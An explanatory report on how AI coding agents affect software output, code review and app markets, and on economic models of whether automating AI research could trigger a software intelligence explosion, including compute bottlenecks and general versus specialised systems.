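*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many non-adopters from the same year may have been using AI privately.

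The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete here means the early version of GitHub Copilot. The agents in the last column edit and run code while the developer watches. A release is a numbered version of a program, packaged for people to use.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
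| Saved changes | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

For the agents, pass-through to releases is under 3% from lines of code but about 31% from pull requests. The second figure is fairer to AI because agents tend to write wordy code, and extra length doesn't make a program more useful.

Busy periods could have inflated these figures, as in the study of Microsoft's engineers. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted one of two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on the number of saved changes. Adopting Docker, which packages programs so that they run on different computers, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%, though Docker itself may have caused some of that. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109%.

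The figure for releases is less reliable. It averages a 29% rise among users of Claude Code with rises of about 1% or less among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents, and those smaller rises could easily be chance. It also excludes most of the sample, because it leaves out anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting an agent. People who published their first product with an agent's help would usually not have been counted.

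### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of steps, each of which combines the output of the step before with further work. If the earlier output grows by a factor of *A* and people do the same amount of work as before, the next step's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*θ* is an elasticity, like those for labour and research. It measures how strongly a step's output depends on the previous step's. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and setting *θ* to 0.3 and *A* to 10 gives the 1.37 from the example above.

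The values that best fit the autocomplete results are about 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, which means that code is a poor substitute for the work of checking and combining it. Applying the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases, turns autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code into a rise of about 9.1% in releases. An infinite amount of code would raise releases by about 9.4%. If the model is right, a tool that only writes code has already delivered nearly all the extra releases it can.

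The figure for agents was 20%, probably because they also help with later steps, such as summarising changes for reviewers. The model also doesn't account for developers adapting by using the time they save to do more review.

A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), argues that economists have imposed a neat hierarchy on messy work, and analyses the results with Amdahl's law instead. Using that law would change the size of the limit but not remove it.

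### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps began to recover modestly after a long decline.

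Yet people didn't use new apps more. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total didn't rise in any of the three stores. The extra apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but hard to find, since people have only so much time to try new software. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they cover barely a year of agents.

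Demirer and colleagues reject the idea that extra apps could help people by suiting small groups better, even if total use stayed the same. Their reason is that a growing share of new apps fail to find even a small audience. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

But the number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number with at least ten would still grow by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. With total use flat, more apps would be sharing the same audience, roughly as in a market with more specialised tools.

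### Inside 718 companies

Public projects and app stores exclude most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied the development of such software at 718 firms. Its data came from Jellyfish, a company that analyses how engineering teams spend their time, and covered about 300 million work events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, between January 2021 and March 2026.

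The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just adopted it with those that hadn't yet. This comparison works if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

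After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, saved changes by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These increases are smaller than those on GitHub, probably because they are averages across everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the new tools. Earlier AI assistants had raised the same measures by only 5% to 12%.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole features that firms completed in Jira, a program for tracking projects. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases were small enough that they could have been chance. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, so anywhere from none to about 40% of the 30% increase in code could have turned into more finished work. Firms might have been completing bigger tasks instead of more of them, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this when they used machine learning to predict how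 long each task should take an engineer.

Work piled up in code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and that reviewers left 35% more comments on each one. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The 49% increase includes time spent waiting in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 49% longer reading each change.

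In Chen and Stratton's model of this bottleneck, AI affects both how much code developers produce and how good it is. Reviewers have more to review when developers produce more code, and each review takes more work if the code is worse. Suppose a firm's reviewers have 100 hours a week and each review takes an hour. They send back 20% of pull requests, which then need a second hour. An average pull request takes 1.2 hours, so they can approve 83 a week. Then developers start using agents and submit 23% more, or about 102 a week, but reviewers send back 40% of them. The average rises to 1.4 hours, and the reviewers can approve only 71 a week.

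The firm can respond by moving people into review. In the study, the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. In the example, 14% more reviewing time would let the firm approve 81 pull requests a week, still slightly fewer than before it had agents. The example's starting numbers are invented, but it illustrates how a firm could write much more code and finish about the same amount of software.

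Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on jobs either. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but for engineers they could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* describes a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That study couldn't count people who had left to work for themselves.

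The review bottleneck may not be the whole explanation. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggested that engineers might be spending the time they save on extra testing or tidying up old code, which improves a product without adding features. Many companies had also kept AI away from their most important work and used it for minor bugs. If that is part of the explanation, pass-through could rise as companies come to trust AI more.

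Data from CircleCI, a company that automatically builds and tests software, also suggest that code is getting stuck before it reaches the main branch, the official version of a team's code. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that automated runs rose by 59%, but that the typical team had 7% fewer on its main branch. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

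### Automating review

But AI may also be able to review and test code. If it can, the low pass-through from faster coding to finished software may be temporary, lasting only until the rest of the work speeds up too.

AI had barely begun to take over code review by the end of Chen and Stratton's data. In March 2026, 80% of the firms were using AI for some review work, but Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that agents wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in fewer than 11% of pull requests. The study therefore shows what happens when AI writes much more code and people still do most of the checking, but not how well a firm would do with AI in both roles.

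Jellyfish gave 18 of its own engineers an AI reviewer called Bugbot. The number of pull requests they completed more than doubled, and was still about double nine months later. Jellyfish also reports that reviewers requested 39% fewer changes and that each developer produced 20% fewer bugs. But the engineers' pull requests were 82% smaller than those of colleagues without the tool, so doubling their number may not have produced more software. Each pull request also took longer to complete, which Jellyfish attributes to competition for the attention of human reviewers, whose workload the tool was meant to reduce.

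Review would matter less if AI wrote better code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at more than 60 million bug fixes to see who had made the previous change to the same file. Each of the three agents it covered had made that change less often than its share of the work would predict. This is evidence against the idea that AI's code causes more bugs, though the previous change to a file isn't always the one that broke it. The result is also compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers send back far more code, since faults that reviewers catch never reach the finished product.

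Some mistakes are hard to catch automatically because the code passes its tests. In one scientific project, a physicist supervising a coding agent found a calculation that had passed its numerical tests but made no physical sense. An AI reviewer with enough knowledge of physics might also have noticed, but if it had been trained on the same data as the coding agent, it might have shared the misunderstanding.

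Each generation of AI tools has moved further along the software production process. Autocomplete only helped to write code. The autonomous agents in Demirer and colleagues' study could also assemble pull requests, but not publish a release. They increased the number of pull requests their users made by 72%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve more of the human bottlenecks.

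How much this would help depends on the rest of the work. In the 100-hour example, making both coding and review ten times faster would cut the total to 55 hours, a speedup of 1.82. Even if both took no time, the other 50 hours would limit the speedup to a factor of two. If coding and review were ten times faster and AI also halved the other 50 hours, the total would fall to 30 hours, a speedup of 3.3. Halving the time for meetings and product decisions would therefore save more than automating review completely.

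In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, reported by IT Brew, 85% said that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab sells software for those later stages, so it has an interest in the answer. Its report also lists legal compliance, security checks and responding to failures as bottlenecks. AI can help with all of these, but a company may still want a person to take responsibility when a mistake could expose its customers' bank details.

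### Who gains when checking is slow

When little of the speedup in coding carries through to finished software, fast coding is less valuable to everyone, so having the best coding agent gives a company a smaller lead. Suppose one company's agent codes ten times faster than people do and its rival has no agent. With the split of hours in the example, the first company would finish only 37% more features in a year, and fewer if its reviewers couldn't keep up. A rival with a slightly worse agent would be much closer behind.

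The remaining work may be harder for makers of general systems. A firm that changes its translation tool mainly has to check translations, while one that changes a general assistant has to check translation, medical advice, programming and whatever else people use it for, because an improvement in one may cause a problem in another. Automated tests can do much of this checking, but a general assistant needs more of them.

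General systems have an advantage when they write tools for their own use. The forecaster that a general AI writes during the bicycle launch doesn't need a release, advertising or an app store listing, and nobody has to maintain it if it isn't needed after the launch. Pass-through from faster coding to finished software should be much higher for a disposable tool like this than for a product with thousands of customers, although someone still has to notice if the forecast is wrong.

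Customers can also build software with coding agents, which threatens firms that sell narrow tools. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. App store figures would miss tools that companies build for their own staff, so the figures may understate how much useful software AI has added.

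Malo and colleagues found little sign of this in the wider market. Purchased software's share of US investment rose, and so did the number of commercial programs people installed. The survey didn't measure how much the abandoned purchases would have cost, or whether the replacements worked well.

Buyers compare the full cost of building a tool, including checks, maintenance and failures, with the full cost of buying one. Say an office pays $3,000 over three years for a program that merges PDF files. An agent might build a replacement for $200, and an employee might spend ten hours testing it at $60 an hour. If the replacement needs two hours of maintenance a month at the same rate, the three-year total is $5,120, and the office should keep its subscription even if the agent's work were free. With only half an hour of maintenance a month, the total falls to $1,880 and the office should build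 its own.

Malo and colleagues expect small, self-contained tools like this one to be easier to replace than large systems with strict legal requirements or many connections to other software. If they are right, customers could use a larger number of narrow tools while the firms that sell the simplest ones lose business. Some of the money would go instead to the companies whose general models write the replacements.

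## Whether faster coding speeds up AI progress itself

An AI company that uses coding agents for its own research doesn't have to win customers or wait for hospitals to change their routines. If its agents help to build a better model, that model can do the next round of research faster, an advantage other software makers don't have. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion". But research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it needs computer chips as well as ideas.

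### A loop that needs no new chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do every job in AI research that a person can do remotely, while the stock of chips stayed the same. They count everything except the chips as software, including a model's design, training method and training data. In a *software intelligence explosion*, improvements in software alone would make AI progress faster and faster.

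The loop could start with an enormous number of automated researchers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, and they expected the number to reach millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might think very inefficiently. If a model needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

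To show how the loop could speed up or slow down, Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the one before. The table compares two rates at which research might get harder.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Time taken | Papers needed, accelerating case | Time taken |
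| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last, but the number of researchers doubles, so each doubling takes less time. If that pattern never changed, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. The pattern would have to break at some point, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

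Eth and Davidson measure the balance between these forces with the *returns to software research*, or *r*. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency, or improves by an equally useful amount, when the total research ever done doubles once. If AI does all the research, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is 3, each takes 37% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Real differences would be somewhat smaller, because the formula ignores the work that researchers duplicate when many of them work at once.

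Progress could be fast even if *r* were below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from better software and more chips combined.

### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess.

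These estimates are rough. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the researchers who published papers, without accounting for how good they were. It also measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one.

Eth and Davidson raised the estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for gains missing from the data, such as better instructions for models and entirely new abilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to decide whether the estimate of *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI could do all the research, the chips stayed fixed and nobody intervened. In *How quick and big would a software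 intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden thought an explosion would probably fit more than three years of recent progress into less than one year. They gave only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

A new model can take months to train, which might stall the loop even if the ideas were good. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, even an endless series of runs would take only 20 months in total. But the company would have less of each gain left for improving the model, and the gains might be too small to do both.

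### Experiments need computing power

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to see whether it works. Thousands of AI researchers could produce ideas much faster than they could test them on a fixed number of chips.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula much like the one that Demirer and colleagues used for software production. If *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power available for experiments, both measured relative to their starting amounts, then

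research output = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

*γ* is the weight on computing power, and *σ* is again the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and computing power. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the available computing power limits output, however much labour is added.

Suppose *σ* is 0.7 and the weights are equal. Ten times as much labour then gives

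[0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.43)]^(−2.33) ≈ 2.4

times the output. A hundred times as much labour gives about 3.7 times the output, and unlimited labour gives about five times. A company could replace its 1,000 researchers with a billion equally good ones and still make progress only about five times as fast, until it got more chips.

Epoch AI took its *σ* of 0.7 from a study of workers and machinery in American manufacturing. It argued that even this degree of dependence would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also noted that progress and computing power for experiments had both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other areas of software. Manufacturing is only a rough guide to AI laboratories, however, and Epoch AI accepted that *σ* might be 1 or higher in AI research.

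The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, 1% more computing power initially helps as much as 1% more labour. If researchers were the scarcer input and labour had a weight of 0.8, unlimited labour would raise output about 43-fold instead of fivefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold, so labour may have become scarcer relative to chips.

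However, when research staff at OpenAI were surveyed about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. This suggests that they would miss a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their colleagues. The answers are hypothetical, and losing colleagues hurts less when agents can take over some of the work.

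Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, they could probably substitute one for the other quite easily. This comparison gave a *σ* of 2.58, high enough that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

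But models were also getting bigger, so each experiment on a model close to the best available needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could run, the estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

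The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training its models. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

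### Can researchers get by with smaller experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Davidson's organisation, Forethought, calls this objection one of the strongest against the idea, but Eth and Davidson offer several replies. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With plenty of AI labour, a company could check every experiment for mistakes before it starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. It could also do more research on methods that need few chips, such as giving models better tools.

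Whether cheaper experiments speed up AI progress depends on which experiments are useful. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of last year's quality. But it will probably also use the gain to improve its best model. If researchers can learn something new only from experiments on models nearly as good as the best one, the number of useful experiments they can run won't increase.

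Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that efficiency gains depend on model size. Improvements in the main stage of training made the largest models about 2.5 times as efficient each year, but small models only about 1.5 times. Some methods therefore seem to help only at large scale, and researchers could miss them in small experiments. Progress with a fixed number of chips might also be slower than the historical record suggests. However, researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected to have more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might find more ways to improve small models.

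In practice, the number of chips will keep growing. If labour is unlimited and *σ* is below 1, the formula makes research output proportional to computing power. Automating research would then cause a large jump in its speed, after which output could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

### New estimates in 2026

If a model represents research labour as a single number, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, in such a model, some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks).

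An explosion in AI progress requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. More capable AI can take on more of those tasks, but without efficiency gains the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must be above 1. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the progress that came from more chips, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

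Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew values for the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could still hold back an explosion that the model allows.

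His estimate for capability assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But the success of OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the type of task. If a few short but essential tasks remain hard to automate, capability could improve more slowly than he estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point a model scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. In their data, making training about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by 6.5 points. At 15% a point, the resulting model would raise research output about 2.5-fold, which is roughly the increase needed for the next improvement of the same size.

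They compare this threshold with what has happened since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points. The engineers probably overestimated the effect as well, so the loop doesn't seem to have been strong enough to meet the threshold over that period.

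The threshold assumes that training efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Tadepalli likewise found that his results depended most on efficiency growth, and that published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of about ten.

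The loop may also be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even if one does, progress might not accelerate, because *r* could be too low or a shortage of chips could still delay experiments.

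### What AI companies measured

OpenAI has published the most detail about which parts of research its agents can do. In its November report, agents had a 35% success rate at launching training runs and were much more reliable at monitoring them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

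These are OpenAI's own estimates. For its September report, an AI agent judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Success rates can also rise because researchers get better at choosing which tasks to hand over, as OpenAI acknowledged in November.

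People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the researchers in charge of the main training stage for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

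The agents' workload grew much faster than any measure of the results. By October the average researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work each day, 11 times as much as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimated that leading models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024.

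On these figures, OpenAI's progress was only about 17% faster than the general trend, and extra chips or staff could explain the difference. But models released in 2026 depend partly on research done before agents did so much of the work, so any large effect might not have appeared yet.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they took and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company published only totals, so outsiders can't check whether the ratings overstate how much the models had automated.

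If the 26% of research work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the speedup can't be worked out from Claude's share of the work alone.

Anthropic reported much more dramatic figures for code in an October securities filing. The company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These are counts of the company's own code and don't measure its quality or importance.

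Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier figure from Anthropic, an eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If the two counts are comparable and code volume measured research speed, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times as fast from one quarter to the next, and there is no sign that it did. An agent can write thousands of lines to test an idea that fails, when a good researcher might have seen that it wasn't worth testing. People also have to check the code, and review became a bottleneck at other companies.

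OpenAI likewise says of its own data that code is easy to count but its connection with research progress is uncertain, and that a failure at any stage of research can hold up the rest. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers who are short of chips need to choose their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments, the same coding agent always runs them, and the model then draws the conclusions. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill.

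Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used the computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. By this measure, models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This result weakens the argument that a shortage of chips would stop the loop, because better choices let a company learn more from the same chips. In the earlier example, with *σ* at 0.7, ten times as much labour raised research output 2.4-fold. If every unit of computing power also became 2.3 times as useful, output would rise about 4.3-fold, and the limit with unlimited labour would rise from about five times the original output to nearly 12 times.

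Eight tasks are a small sample, though, and a recruited expert may know less about a company's models than the people who built them. The hardest choices in a laboratory also involve whole research programmes that can take months to produce results. Many of OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than their agents at judging which ideas deserve attention.

### Does the loop need a general system?

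An AI can improve training methods without being able to do unrelated work such as advertising. In their equations, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A collection of specialised research tools, of the kind Drexler expected, could therefore drive this feedback loop in principle.

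Whitfill and Wu mention the early example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model to search for better algorithms. It found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%, and it didn't need to run the laboratory to do so.

Specialised tools could also run out of things to improve. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and a tool can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until something improves the other process. A company could build a second tool, but somebody would first have to notice that the other process was now limiting progress.

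Full automation would probably take broader abilities, as Epoch AI argued about research jobs in general. Eth and Davidson's model also starts with AI that can do every remote job in AI research, a demanding standard even though it leaves out most other work. A partial loop could begin earlier, with specialised tools doing some jobs and people doing the rest, but the people would limit its speed.

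TasteVal shows that research work can be divided between systems in at least one important way, since one system chose the experiments and another ran them. However, the system that chose them was a general model. AI companies also use general models for many other research tasks, but their measurements don't show that a set of specialised models would do worse.

A loop that ran mainly on narrow abilities might not produce better general AI. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely, at least at first, in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become extremely good at improving its own code while making slow progress at managing a business. But a narrow research system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could improve their work in almost every field.

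## When one general system is cheaper than many specialised ones

Even if a set of specialised tools could do everything a general system can, the general system may cost less. Matthew Barnett raised this point about four years after Drexler's report. He took the report to describe a world in which developers train a model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. Modern models cost so much to train that training one for every task would be extremely wasteful. Developers instead train one *foundation model* on a broad range of data, then adapt it to each task for a small fraction of the original cost.

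Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. If each task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, companies will start with the most profitable tasks and may take decades to reach the rest. But if a general system costs $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task costs $1 trillion and each later one costs $1 billion. Ten tasks would cost about $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Automation could then quickly spread to almost every task, in the kind of single large step that Hanson thought unlikely.

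### The break-even point

Barnett's example can be extended to show how many tasks a general system must cover before it becomes the cheaper choice. The extension is only an illustration, and Barnett didn't make it himself. If *c* is the cost of building one narrow tool, *F* the cost of creating the general system and *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, then *N* narrow tools cost *N* × *c*, while the general system costs *F* + *N* × *a*. The two are equal when

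*N* = *F*/(*c* − *a*).

The table gives costs in billions of dollars.

| | Narrow tool (*c*) | General system (*F*) | Adapting it (*a*) | Break-even number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barnett's figures | 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 1 |
| Only narrow tools become 100 times cheaper | 10 | 999 | 1 | 111 |
| Only narrow tools become 500 times cheaper | 2 | 999 | 1 | 999 |
| Everything becomes 100 times cheaper | 10 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

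Faster development therefore changes the result only if it cuts some costs more than others. If a narrow tool became as cheap to build as the general system is to adapt, the general system would never recover its creation cost. Making adaptation cheaper has less effect while narrow tools still cost much more than adaptation. If a narrow tool costs $10 billion (*c*), cutting the cost of adaptation (*a*) from $1 billion to nothing lowers the break-even point only from 111 tasks to 100.

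Coding agents probably reduce *c* more than *F* when the narrow tools are ordinary software, such as a booking system, because most of the cost of such software is paying the people who write and maintain it. Creating a leading general model also takes a huge amount of computing power, which faster programming doesn't directly make cheaper. The difference is smaller when the narrow tools are AI models, since they need training too. Coding agents could also reduce *F* by helping researchers find better training methods.

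The formula is for a single buyer who pays for everything. A hospital that uses a general model pays only for access, because the developer spreads *F* across millions of customers. The maker of a narrow medical tool can buy the same access and adapt the model, without having to pay *F* or build a model from scratch. The formula also uses the same automation cost for every task and leaves out running costs and quality.

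### Small models inside agents

Barnett expected some specialisation to remain because general models cost more to run. After adapting a model to a task, its developer will want to shrink it as far as they can while keeping the results acceptable. Barnett thought a translation model could become much smaller, but a model doing a chief executive's job might need as much breadth as possible.

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, apply a similar argument to the work inside AI agents. They call a model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent calls a language model many times during a job, often for repetitive tasks such as filling in a request in the exact format another program expects. A small model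 trained on that format could do this without having unrelated abilities. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

Small models could take over an estimated 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent systems, according to *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running AI models. If every large-model call cost the same, this would cut an agent's running costs by between 36% and 68%. At least 80% of the remaining bill would go on the large model, which would handle the less predictable work.

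A company can train these small models on recorded requests to the large model and the answers it gave. Suppose the company pays 1 cent each time a general model sorts a customer complaint, and a small model would do it for 0.05 cents. If the small model costs $20,000 to build and test, the company must sort about 2.1 million complaints to recover that. If coding agents cut the building and testing cost to $2,000, it needs to sort only about 210,000, and a specialised model becomes worthwhile for many more tasks.

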